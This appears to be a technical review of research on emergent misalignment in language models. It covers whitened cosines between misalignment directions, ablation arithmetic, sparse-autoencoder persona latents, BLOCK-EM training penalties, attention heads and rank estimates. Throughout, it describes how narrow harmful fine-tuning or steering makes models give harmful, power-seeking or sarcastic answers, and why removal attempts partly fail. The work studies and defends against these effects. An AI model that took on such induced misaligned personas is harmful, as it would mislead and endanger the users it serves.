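A high cosine can also come from the way activations vary in general. In a transformer, activations vary far more along some directions than others. If two mean-difference directions both include a large component along one of these, their cosine will be high even if they have little else in common. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this with whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. At each layer, the calculation has four steps:

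1. Subtract the misaligned average from each misaligned activation, and the aligned average from each aligned one. This leaves only the variation within each group.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of what is left. It records how much the activations vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together.
3. Mix Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, Σ̂ = (1 − λ)Σ + λσ²I, where σ² is the average variance and λ is between 0 and 1. This is necessary because a few hundred answers cannot reliably determine a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns.
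4. Multiply both directions by Σ̂^(−1/2) and take the cosine of the results.

For two directions d₁ and d₂, this gives

whitened cosine = d₁ᵀΣ̂⁻¹d₂ / √[(d₁ᵀΣ̂⁻¹d₁)(d₂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹d₂)]

Two fine-tunes' directions can have a high cosine only because both have a large component along an activation that varies a lot anyway. Suppose a model has two activations that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and two fine-tunes have directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). The ordinary cosine between them is (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these are at right angles.

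Whitening made a large difference in Qwen2.5-32B. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Even the directions that Drake and Eberstadt obtained by training the base and chat versions of the model on the same insecure code fell from about 0.80 to 0.31. The whitened cosines for all six pairs of datasets were:

| Training data compared | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
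| Insecure code, medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical advice, financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code, extreme sports | 0.11 |
| Medical advice, extreme sports | 0.10 |
| Financial advice, extreme sports | 0.04 |
| Insecure code, financial advice | 0.03 |

All six cosines are above the level that Drake and Eberstadt found for a control direction unrelated to misalignment, so they probably reflect some real overlap. But they are far below the cosines between directions from a single dataset, which were 0.75 to 0.84 when the researchers repeated the insecure-code training with different random seeds. The cosine between the code and medical advice directions ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 depending on the seed, so it is clearly the largest of the six, but the order of the other five is uncertain.

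The way the researchers obtained the directions probably doesn't explain the low values. All four directions came from answers to the same eight questions, which should make them more alike. The code direction came from a LoRA fine-tune and the others from full fine-tuning, but the largest overlap is between two directions from different fine-tuning methods. The code–medical value stayed between 0.27 and 0.29 when the researchers changed the amount of mixing in step 3.

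Ablation uses an ordinary dot product, so the ordinary cosine between two directions determines how much of one disappears when a researcher removes the other. The whitened cosine is a better guide to whether two models use the same features to distinguish misaligned from aligned answers. An ordinary cosine of 0.57 between the financial-advice and sports-advice directions could therefore mean that removing one model's direction from the other is partly effective, even if the models share few specific features.

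Whitening can also reveal agreement. In the two-activation model, the directions (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. After whitening they become (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1), with a cosine of 0.83. A difference between code and prose could similarly hide a shared component if that difference lies along a direction of high variance. Li and colleagues found near-zero cosines between code and advice, but these are ordinary cosines, so they don't rule this out.

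### What a mismatched direction leaves behind

How close do two directions have to be for one to substitute for the other in an ablation? Let u be the unit direction that carries a model's misalignment, and d̂ the unit direction that the researcher removes. If their cosine is c, then

d̂ = cu + sw

where w is a unit vector at right angles to u, and s = √(1 − c²). Suppose an activation h has component a along u and component b along w. Its component along d̂ is ca + sb. Ablation subtracts that amount of d̂, and a fraction c of what it subtracts lies along u. The component that remains along u is therefore

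h′·u = a − c(ca + sb) = (1 − c²)a − csb

When b is zero, the share that remains is 1 − c², as in the simpler calculation for a badly estimated direction. With the cross-seed cosines of 0.75 and 0.84, removing a direction estimated on a model trained with the same dataset and recipe but a different seed could leave about 44% or 29% of the component in place. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula applies to ordinary cosines, and Drake and Eberstadt use the cross-seed values as a ceiling for their whitened cosines.

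Ablating a direction from a different dataset usually leaves more of the component than ablating one from the same dataset. The medical and financial advice directions in Olmo have a cosine of 0.77, so ablating one leaves 41% of the component along the other. The cosine of 0.57 between financial and sports advice in Qwen leaves 68%, and the cosine of 0.46 between medical advice and its code version leaves 79%. At a cosine of −0.04, ablating the other dataset's direction removes less than 0.2%.

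Behavior may not change in proportion to the component. Suppose a later layer produces harmful advice whenever the component is above 2, and the component starts at 5. If ablation leaves 44% of it, the component is 2.2 and the advice is still harmful, but if ablation leaves 29%, the component is about 1.5 and the advice is harmless. A modest difference between two directions taken from other fine-tunes could therefore decide whether the ablation appears to fail or succeed completely.

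The term −csb can also make a foreign ablation increase the component it was supposed to remove. For example, if c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = −3, the first term is 0.75 and −csb is about 1.3, so the component roughly doubles. This happens because the activation has a negative component along d̂, and setting that component to zero moves the activation toward u.

### Ablations with a foreign direction

Drake and Eberstadt ablated the insecure-code direction in their bad-medical Qwen2.5-32B. This did not remove the model's misalignment, while ablating the model's own direction removed about half of it. The formula predicts a failure like this if the ordinary cosine is near the whitened value of 0.27, because the ablation would then leave about 93% of the component.

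Ablating their trait-based vector in its best band also failed, leaving 27.3% of answers misaligned. That band was the last layer, so the failure is weak evidence about how similar the directions are. Their direct comparison of the vector with the insecure-code direction is more useful. The ordinary cosine was 0.35 to 0.55, depending on the seed, and the whitened cosine was 0.07 to 0.17.

These two directions also had different effects when the researchers added them to the original chat model. The trait-based vector could misalign it, but the insecure-code direction at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. However, in models that shared only pretraining with the model it came from, the insecure-code direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time across three training seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A direction's effect therefore depends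 on the model it is added to, and is not always stronger in a more closely related model.

When Li and colleagues ablated the insecure-code direction from the bad-medical fine-tune of Olmo-3.1-32B at layer 32, the misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Ablating the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. General damage to the model is an unlikely cause of the increase, since only coherent answers count as misaligned.

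The overlap between the two directions probably doesn't explain the rise either. With c = −0.04, the remaining component is about a + 0.04b, so doubling it would require b to be 25 times as large as a. It seems more likely that the medical model's activations had a component along the insecure-code direction that suppressed misalignment, similar to the guardrail that Aneja and colleagues proposed for their "Evil" vector. Li and colleagues don't report a random ablation alongside these rates, so removing other heavily used directions at layer 32 might have had the same effect.

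Both failed transfers applied a code direction to a medical model. They are strong evidence against a single direction shared by all emergent misalignment, but weak evidence about transfer between advice datasets, where the cosine similarities are much higher. Soligo and colleagues ran ablations in other fine-tunes of the same model, which Haseeb and Tahir describe as suppressing misalignment across models. Ablating a financial or sports direction in one of the 32-billion-parameter medical models would be a good test of whether this holds more widely.

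### Reconciling the results

Data format accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. Most of the high values are for pairs of prose datasets, and Li and colleagues found lower cosines when one dataset was code. Before whitening, their results are consistent with the 2025 finding for advice data, but not with its extension to every dataset.

Format does not explain the pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, where code and medical advice have the largest whitened overlap, while financial and sports advice, both prose datasets, have almost no overlap with each other. Whitening explains part of this, but the ordinary cosine between financial and sports advice was already only 0.57. Training method could also matter. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned their insecure-code models, while Drake and Eberstadt had to take their code direction from LoRA because full fine-tuning on code produced almost no broad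 misalignment. The two groups also used different models, and Drake and Eberstadt trained theirs without the usual chat formatting. Computing both kinds of cosine on the same models would show how much each difference contributes.

What the high values mean depends on the null they are compared with. Random LoRA weights are a good check on the arithmetic behind the 0.90 index, but they haven't been trained on advice of any kind, and harmless training can produce similar shifts too. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, the chat model moved back toward its base version whether they trained it on secure or insecure code, and each shift had a cosine of −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from the base model to the chat model. If the shifts were otherwise unrelated, this movement alone would give a harmful and a harmless fine-tune a cosine of about 0.6. The shift from LoRA training on insecure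 code had a cosine of only 0.11 with the persona direction.

Nadaf removed a common component, which partly guards against this problem, and the index stayed at 0.90. But in another experiment, a mixture of harmless data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, nearly as much as the 128.2 nats from an equally large harmful mixture. Much of what advice-trained models have in common could therefore come from learning to give short, confident advice. Models trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would be a better null. If their shifts also had an index near 0.90, the agreement would not be evidence of a shared misalignment direction.

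## Misalignment carried by several features and layers

Several features can each make a language model misaligned, and harmful fine-tuning also weakens features that help keep it aligned. A mean-difference direction combines these changes in one vector, so it can't show how many there are or which affect behavior. Sparse autoencoders let researchers study the features separately. Wang and colleagues trained one on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, called its decoder vector.

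### Finding the features that matter

Wang and colleagues searched for latents that control misalignment in three steps:

1. Run GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and compute how much the average activation of each latent rises. Keep the 1,000 latents that rise most.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o by adding each latent's decoder vector to its activations, always at the same strength. Keep the 40 latents that cause the most misalignment.
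3. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment at that strength.

The steering steps are necessary because a latent can become more active without causing harm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same domain, which cancels changes due to the subject matter. Even so, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment, and many tracked conversation structure or particular tokens.

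Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 features per model from a group that fine-tuning had strongly changed, choosing those whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or similar themes. Steering with a fifth of these caused misalignment. The size of a feature's change did not predict how effectively it caused misalignment. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same group. At the best steering strength for each feature, the random ones caused misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

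### The misaligned-persona latents in GPT-4o

The toxic persona latent was the strongest of Wang and colleagues' ten latents. They number it #10 because its activation rose tenth most. Adding it alone made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character who wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The next three were sarcastic advice (#89), sarcasm and satire (#31), and sarcasm in fiction (#55). Wang and colleagues call these sarcastic personas because in chat data they are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic. The other six were descriptions of what not to do (#340), conflict in fiction (#274), miscellaneous fiction (#401), understatement (#249), scathing reviews (#269) and first-person narrative (#573). Some of the decoder vectors overlap, especially those related to sarcasm, but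 none are equivalent, so deleting one would remove only part of another.

The latents also cause different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while the sarcasm and satire latent could cause factual errors. The sarcasm in fiction latent had the strongest effect on how often answers were satirical or absurd. It was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more such answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The understatement latent was more active in the models trained on subtly wrong advice. No fine-tuned model's mix of misbehavior matched the mix from steering with any single latent, which is good evidence that fine-tuning acts through several of them.

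A single feature can still cause a lot of misalignment on its own. Gemma 3 27B has a feature that responds to attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an evil mode. When Vetter and colleagues steered the original model with this feature, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 35% for their most misaligned fine-tune. But steering can make a feature far more active than fine-tuning does, so this result does not mean that the fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on that feature.

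Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model is a better test of this. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B could not re-align the misaligned versions of those models across all three training domains. Subtracting another Gemma 2 feature, which produces megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in every domain. A researcher who deletes the direction that causes the most misalignment could therefore choose the wrong one.

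Subtracting a feature may suppress misalignment even when ablating it would not, because a strong subtraction can push the model toward the opposite of the feature instead of just removing it. The results from Wang and colleagues and from Vetter and colleagues therefore don't show how much misalignment would remain after deleting a single latent.

### Helpful features that fine-tuning weakens

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked in GPT-4o for latents whose activity fell rather than rose, and examined the 1,000 with the largest drops. Adding back some of these latents one at a time re-aligned the misaligned models. Seven of the ten that worked best respond to explanations, advice or answers in question-and-answer text.

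Latent #-1, whose activity had fallen the most, was the best at re-aligning the models. Adding it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas each of the other re-aligning latents increased incoherence. In chat data, #-1 is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent is more active there. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

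Many of these helpful latents caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o, while the misaligned-persona latents could both cause and suppress it. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the helpful features as protection against it.

OpenAI steered with the assistant latent at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the median length of an activation, which could be much more than fine-tuning had removed. The experiment shows that this latent can override misalignment, but not that its loss caused the misalignment or that restoring its normal level would be enough to correct the model's behavior.

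Open models show a similar pattern. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features related to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Strengthening these features reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting harmful ones. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reached a related result in *Delta-Crosscoder* with a different method. It learns one set of latents for the original and fine-tuned models together and reserves most of them for differences between the two. In misaligned fine-tunes, the latents with the strongest steering effects included one for a toxic persona and one for a safety persona that responds to apologies, refusals and ethical language. They examined only three latents per model, so they could not have found more than three.

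Deleting a harmful direction cannot replace a helpful one that fine-tuning has weakened. Let b be the unit direction of a harmful feature and g the unit direction of a helpful one. After ablation of b, the component of an activation h along g is

h′·g = h·g − (h·b)(b·g)

If the two directions are at right angles, b·g is zero and the helpful component stays at its weakened level. If they point partly in opposite directions, ablation can raise the helpful component. The increase depends on their overlap and the size of the harmful component, not on how much of the helpful feature the model has lost.

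A mean-difference direction can capture both a stronger harmful feature and a weaker helpful one, but ablating it doesn't fully reverse either change. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for the harmful feature and the second for the helpful one. Misaligned answers average (3, 1) and aligned answers average (0, 4), so the mean difference is d = (3, −3). Ablating d turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), which is still short of the aligned average of (0, 4) on both features.

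This happens because ablation sets the component along d to zero, while in aligned answers it is negative. Much of the misalignment could therefore survive ablation even if the researcher has estimated d perfectly and no other direction matters. Subtracting d instead turns (3, 1) into (0, 4), the aligned average. But it also turns an activation already at (0, 4) into (−3, 7), which is further than any aligned answer needs to go.

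### How BLOCK-EM chooses its latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, looked for latents that fine-tuning had moved in either direction. They then trained the model again with a penalty that discourages these changes. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, bad financial advice and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32. They selected latents in three stages:

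1. **Activation shift.** They compared the original and misaligned models on Wang and colleagues' 44 questions, and kept the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. **Inducing and repairing misalignment.** They pushed each latent in the original model the way fine-tuning had moved it, and measured how much misalignment this induced. They then pushed the latent the opposite way in the misaligned model and measured how much misalignment this repaired. They added the two effects and kept up to 40 latents from each group.
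3. **Ranking under a limit on incoherence.** They tried a range of strengths for each remaining latent, and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. For the main set, they required each latent to both induce and repair some misalignment at this limit, then ranked by repair alone.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept 20 latents. Some have a positive sign, which means fine-tuning strengthens them, and others have a negative sign, which means fine-tuning weakens them. They don't report how many there are of each. The penalty applies when a positive latent becomes more active than in the original model, or when a negative latent becomes less active.

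The steering tests improved the choice of latents to penalize. Penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 with the largest shifts reduced it only partly. Penalizing the latents chosen by the full selection, which included the steering tests, reduced it much more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured these results on 29 questions they hadn't used to choose the latents, so the advantage extends beyond the selection questions.

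The signs of the latents also matter, since randomly swapping them among the same 20 latents made the penalty much less effective. Penalizing only the positive latents or only the negative ones worked less well than penalizing both, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that misalignment involves losses as well as gains. This second result is weaker evidence than the sign swap because each group has fewer than 20 latents, and a smaller set might work less well whatever its signs.

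The rule for selecting the main set may also leave out useful features. OpenAI found that many protective latents can repair misalignment but can barely induce it, and the rule drops any latent that does not induce it at all. Misalignment eventually returns when training continues under the penalty, so the 20 latents do not cover every feature that can support it.

### Attention heads in different fine-tunes

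Misalignment also depends on where in the network these features arise. The three Qwen2.5-3B fine-tunes that Haseeb and Tahir compared in October 2026 share three of their top five attention heads, but the other two differ in each model. They are in layers 17 and 20 of the medical model, 19 and 22 of the financial model, and 18 and 21 of the sports model. Any two models share seven of their top ten heads, and their rank correlations over all 368 heads range from 0.46 to 0.60.

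Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behavior. As each model generated answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the misalignment rates.

| Training data | Unedited | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
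| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were at least as coherent after the replacement, so damage to the models doesn't explain the drop in misalignment. If the floor is zero, about 59% of the misalignment remained in the medical model, 25% in the financial model and 27% in the sports model. These shares are imprecise because each rate comes from only nine questions with 16 answers each. In the medical model, the advantage over random heads could be from about 2 to 20 percentage points.

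Because the new outputs come from the original model, this edit can restore helpful components that fine-tuning had weakened in those heads, as well as delete a harmful direction. Some misalignment still remained, so it must reach the answers some other way, for example through other heads or the MLPs.

The internal measurements also suggest that other components contribute. Copying the five heads from a fine-tuned model into the original moved its activations at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction, by about 22% of the full difference between the two models for medical advice, 48% for financial advice and 52% for sports. The medical heads accounted for the least of the internal change, and replacing them also removed the least misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir ranked only heads before layer 23, so they would have missed any important heads in later layers.

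The important heads are spread over layers 17 to 22, which is a problem for an edit at a single layer. An ablation at layer 18 misses what the later heads add. An ablation at layer 23 can remove all of the heads' contributions along the chosen direction, but the layers in between have already used those contributions.

### Where the persona direction changes

The direction can also change from layer to layer. In *Steering at the Source*, the attention-layer study from March 2026, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors for six personas, including an evil one, throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used contrasting prompts, as in *Persona Vectors*, and did not study misaligned fine-tunes, so their results may not transfer fully to emergent misalignment.

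In both Qwen and Llama, the persona direction changes gradually through the early layers, turns sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 of 28 in Qwen, layer 14 of 32 in Llama), and then stays stable through the last layer. For all six personas, three heads in each of these layers contribute most to the new direction. Persona expression dropped sharply when Izawa and colleagues set the outputs of high-contribution heads in Qwen's layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, but not when they removed random heads.

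For example, if the persona component is (1, 0) before the turn and the attention layer adds (0, 3), the component becomes (1, 3). The cosine between the early and late directions is then 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is how closely a vector taken from one layer matches the persona direction at the other layer, where it is removed.

- **Early vector, removed after the turn.** This changes (1, 3) to (0, 3). About 95% of the component's length remains, including everything that the attention layer added.
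- **Late vector, removed before the turn.** This changes (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3). If the attention layer still adds (0, 3), the result is (0.9, 2.7), which is exactly 90% of the original component.

In a real model, the second edit could do more than this, because it might change what the attention layer adds. It would work well if the three heads depended strongly on the part it removed. A vector taken after the turn should also match the persona direction at any later layer, but a late edit has fewer layers in which to affect the answer.

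Features before the turn can still have a large effect. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that caused misalignment were at layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen, each before that model's turn. BLOCK-EM's latents in Llama come from layer 20, after the turn. The turn is therefore probably not the only place where misalignment arises. An earlier feature could affect which persona the later heads produce, even if its direction is quite different from the late persona direction.

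The last layers seem to be a poor place to intervene. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their selection at layer 32 of Llama, the penalty worked much less well than at layer 20. Part of the gap may come from the layer 32 autoencoder, which was trained on the base model instead of the chat model. Vetter and colleagues found effective features only in middle layers, but they concentrated their steering there, so their result is weaker evidence against other layers.

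One extraction layer may not be enough for every model. In Gemma-3-12B, Izawa and colleagues found several sharp turns, and the important heads were spread over several attention layers. A vector extracted between two turns could poorly match the layers before the first turn and after the second. Even ablating it at every layer would miss persona components that point in other directions. For such a model, researchers would need to estimate a new direction after each turn.

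## Estimating how many dimensions carry misalignment

Estimates of how many dimensions carry misalignment range from one to a few hundred, mainly because they count different things. Researchers use the word "rank" for at least three quantities:

- The activation rank is the number of directions that account for most of the variation in a set of activations.
- The update rank is the number of independent directions in the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix.
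- The removal count is the smallest number of directions that a researcher has to remove from the activations to stop the misbehavior.

Someone who wants to repair a model needs to know the removal count, but nearly all published estimates are of the activation rank or the update rank, which do not determine it.

### Why the three counts differ

Rank-1 LoRA adds baᵀ to a weight matrix, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, the output changes by (a·x)b, which always lies along b. But researchers usually change many matrices at once. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, each with two matrices that write to the residual stream, so a rank-1 change to all of them can add up to 128 directions. The activation rank can therefore be much higher than the update rank. It can also be much lower if a matrix's inputs are all close to their average x̄, because even a full-rank change ΔW then moves every output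 by roughly ΔWx̄, which is a single direction.

Very little of a misaligned model's weight update lies along the directions that researchers find in activations. Drake and Eberstadt measured the share along the persona direction in layers 49 to 53 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A random direction would hold 1/5,120 of the update's squared size, or about 0.02%. After LoRA training on insecure code, the persona direction held 3.7 times as much, or 0.07%. Nadaf found that twelve directions from a persona subspace held about 0.3% of the weight change in published misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared with 0.23% expected by chance. Such a small share can still matter if it pushes the activations the same way on every input while the effects of the rest largely cancel out.

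The removal count can differ from both ranks. For example, a fine-tuned model might have activations (3, 0) for some misaligned answers and (0, 3) for others, with a later layer that produces harmful advice whenever either number exceeds 1. Adding one direction to the aligned model is enough to misalign it, but a researcher has to remove two to repair it, because ablating any single direction leaves at least one kind of answer with a number of 1.5 or more.

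Now suppose the misaligned answers have activations (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the later layer produces harmful advice only when both numbers exceed 1. The activations vary in two dimensions, and both numbers have to change to misalign the original model. Yet ablating either number stops the harmful advice. So the number of directions needed to cause misalignment sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number a researcher has to remove.

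### From activation differences to a single number

A researcher can estimate an activation rank in four steps:

1. Collect pairs of activations that differ in the property of interest, such as a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question, and subtract one from the other.
2. Stack the N differences as the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the d entries in the residual stream.
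3. Compute the singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space. The squared singular value σᵢ² is the sum of the squared components of all the differences along direction i, and the decomposition lists the directions from the largest to the smallest.
4. Divide each squared singular value by their total to get shares pᵢ, and summarize the shares in one number.

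The result depends on whether the researcher subtracts the mean difference from every row before step 3. Without this subtraction, the first direction is often close to the mean-difference direction. With it, the spectrum describes only how the pairs vary around the mean difference, which is closer to what remains after ablating the mean-difference direction.

Suppose the squared singular values are 10, 4, 1 and 1. They add up to 16, so the shares are 62.5%, 25%, 6.25% and 6.25%. The first two directions hold 87.5% and the first three 93.75%, so it takes three to reach 90%. The participation ratio is 16²/(10² + 4² + 1² + 1²) = 256/118, or about 2.2. The entropy of the shares is 0.987, so the entropy effective rank is e^0.987, or about 2.7. If all four shares were equal, both measures would be exactly 4.

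The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a long tail of 100 weak directions, each with a squared singular value of 0.05.

| Summary | Formula | 10, 4, 1, 1 | With the weak tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first direction | p₁ | 62.5% | 47.6% |
| Number needed for 90% | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 3 | 62 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.7 | 11 |
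| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The four strong directions are the same in both columns, but the number of directions needed for 90% rises from 3 to 62, while the stable rank hardly changes. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report two dimensions or sixty for the second spectrum without miscalculating. The same measure name can also refer to different formulas. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) computes the entropy effective rank from the singular values instead of their squares, which would give 3.6 instead of 2.7 for the first spectrum.

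### Estimates from activations

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) report that ten directions hold 60 to 70% of the information about misalignment. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, on photographs of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They then recorded the model's final-token activations on unrelated questions and decomposed 2,560 of these activation vectors. They chose ten directions because the curve of explained variance flattens at about ten.

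This result is weak evidence about how many directions carry misalignment. Gulati and Raval recorded the original model's activations but did not subtract them from the fine-tuned model's before the decomposition, so the ten directions reflect anything that varies between answers, including the topic. An aligned model's top ten directions might also hold close to 60 or 70% of the variance, because its activations are far from random too. In a random matrix with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns (the width of Gemma's residual stream), the top ten would hold only about 1.5%.

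Gulati and Raval's experiment is more informative about how update rank relates to activation rank. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapter from 8 to 256. As the rank increased, the average misalignment score on questions about images rose from 39 to 71 out of 100, but the activations remained concentrated in a few directions at every rank.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations to measure how LoRA fine-tuning shifts activations on the prompts, without answers. They then used between 1 and 128 of the main components of the shifts on training prompts to rebuild the shift on each evaluation prompt. They found moderate to high similarity between the two sets of shifts.

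The number of components in such a reconstruction is easy to misread, because the rebuilt shift also includes the average shift μ on the training prompts:

x̂ = μ + Σⱼ ((x − μ)·vⱼ)vⱼ

Here x is the true shift on an evaluation prompt and the vⱼ are the components. Suppose x is the sum of μ, with length 4, and a perpendicular part with length 3. The cosine similarity between x and μ is then 4/5 = 0.8, without any components. Zhang and colleagues also report the cosine with μ alone, which is the right baseline for judging how much the components add.

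### Nadaf's persona subspaces

Nadaf's comparison is better controlled, because it runs the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answer twice, once with a reckless description of the writer and once with a cautious one. In each of the four domains, Nadaf took the difference between the two runs for 12 prompts at 24 layers, which gives 288 rows. The top four singular directions of these rows form the domain's subspace. Stacking the four subspaces gives 16 directions, and the top eight singular directions of that stack form a shared core.

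Nadaf chose the numbers four and eight before the run, rather than measuring them, so that the subspaces for persona, writing style and topic would have the same size. The stable rank of the persona differences was between 2.01 and 2.33, depending on the domain, so the strongest direction held 43 to 50% of their squared size. The stable rank doesn't show how much of that squared size the four chosen directions hold in total.

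Even a stable rank of 2 could partly result from pooling layers. If the persona direction were (1, 0) in half of the layers and (0, 1) in the other half, with equal strength, the pooled differences would have a stable rank of 2 even though each layer had only one direction. This is a realistic concern because Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions turn sharply at a particular attention layer in other models.

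Nadaf found almost the same stable rank for writing style (2.15 to 2.47) and a higher one for topic (2.80 to 4.31). A low activation rank is therefore not specific to misalignment and may be typical of differences between two short descriptions of a writer.

The overlaps between the subspaces are more informative than their ranks. The average squared cosine between two domains' persona subspaces is 0.513, equivalent to sharing about two of the four dimensions. The shared core captures 89% of the code subspace and 94% of the sports subspace, with the other two in between. Chance is a poor baseline for these figures because Nadaf built the core from the same four subspaces, so an eight-dimensional core would capture half of them on average even if all 16 directions were at right angles. The measured shares are well above half, so the four domains have a lot in common.

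Style subspaces overlap even more from one domain to another, so Nadaf also tested whether the persona core lies inside the style core. For two cores with orthonormal bases A and B of eight directions each, the overlap is

overlap = (1/8)‖AᵀB‖² = (1/8)Σcos²θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two cores. The overlap was 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic, compared with about 0.0016 for random cores. This is equivalent to sharing about 1.5 of eight dimensions with style and 0.8 with topic. Both values are below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. The persona core is therefore mostly separate from writing style, although a reckless writer also seems to write somewhat differently.

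Although the dimensions are separate from style, some may not concern misalignment. For interventions, Nadaf used a version with separate four-dimensional subspaces at layers 18, 24 and 30. This version had an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, which distinguishes the model's default assistant from other characters, so it may partly represent whether the model acts as an assistant. Nadaf also extracted these subspaces from a model that was reading, so the extraction alone cannot show whether the model uses the same directions when it produces harmful answers.

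### Estimates from weight updates

In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar ways. The weight updates had relatively high cosine similarities and shared lower-dimensional subspaces. Models with weights halfway between those of two fine-tuned models were still coherent and broadly misaligned. Another version of the paper also reports convergence in the models' internal features.

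This is evidence for shared directions in the weights, but not for a particular number of them. The interpolation result could also occur without shared directions, if half of each update were enough to misalign the model. Adding updates does not always strengthen their effect. Nadaf added the weight changes from four single-domain adapters without further training, and three of the four adapters each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the combination did.

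Nadaf's participation ratio of 3.55 also belongs to weight space. From each of three misaligned fine-tunes, Nadaf took the four strongest output directions of the weight update and combined them into a core of eight. The next step was to measure how quickly the original model's next-token predictions change as its weights move along each of the eight directions. If eᵢ is this sensitivity, or curvature, for direction i, the participation ratio is

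PR = (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ²

The ratio was 3.55 for the misaligned fine-tunes' core and 7.12 for a random core of the same size, where 8 would mean equal curvature in every direction. The misaligned core's ratio is low because a few directions affect predictions very strongly, not because some have almost no effect. Its total curvature was 6.9 times that of the random core, and even its least sensitive direction was about three times as sensitive as the random core's least sensitive one.

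The figure describes how strongly certain weight changes disturb the model's predictions in general, harmful or not, so it does not mean that misalignment has about three and a half dimensions. Nadaf did not build a comparable core from harmless fine-tunes, which might show the same concentration. Nadaf also did not measure the overlap between the weight core and the activation subspaces, so the two could be quite different.

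Training with low-rank adapters gives the clearest evidence that misalignment can arise from a small update. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code using LoRA adapters of four different ranks, with one training run per rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
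| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

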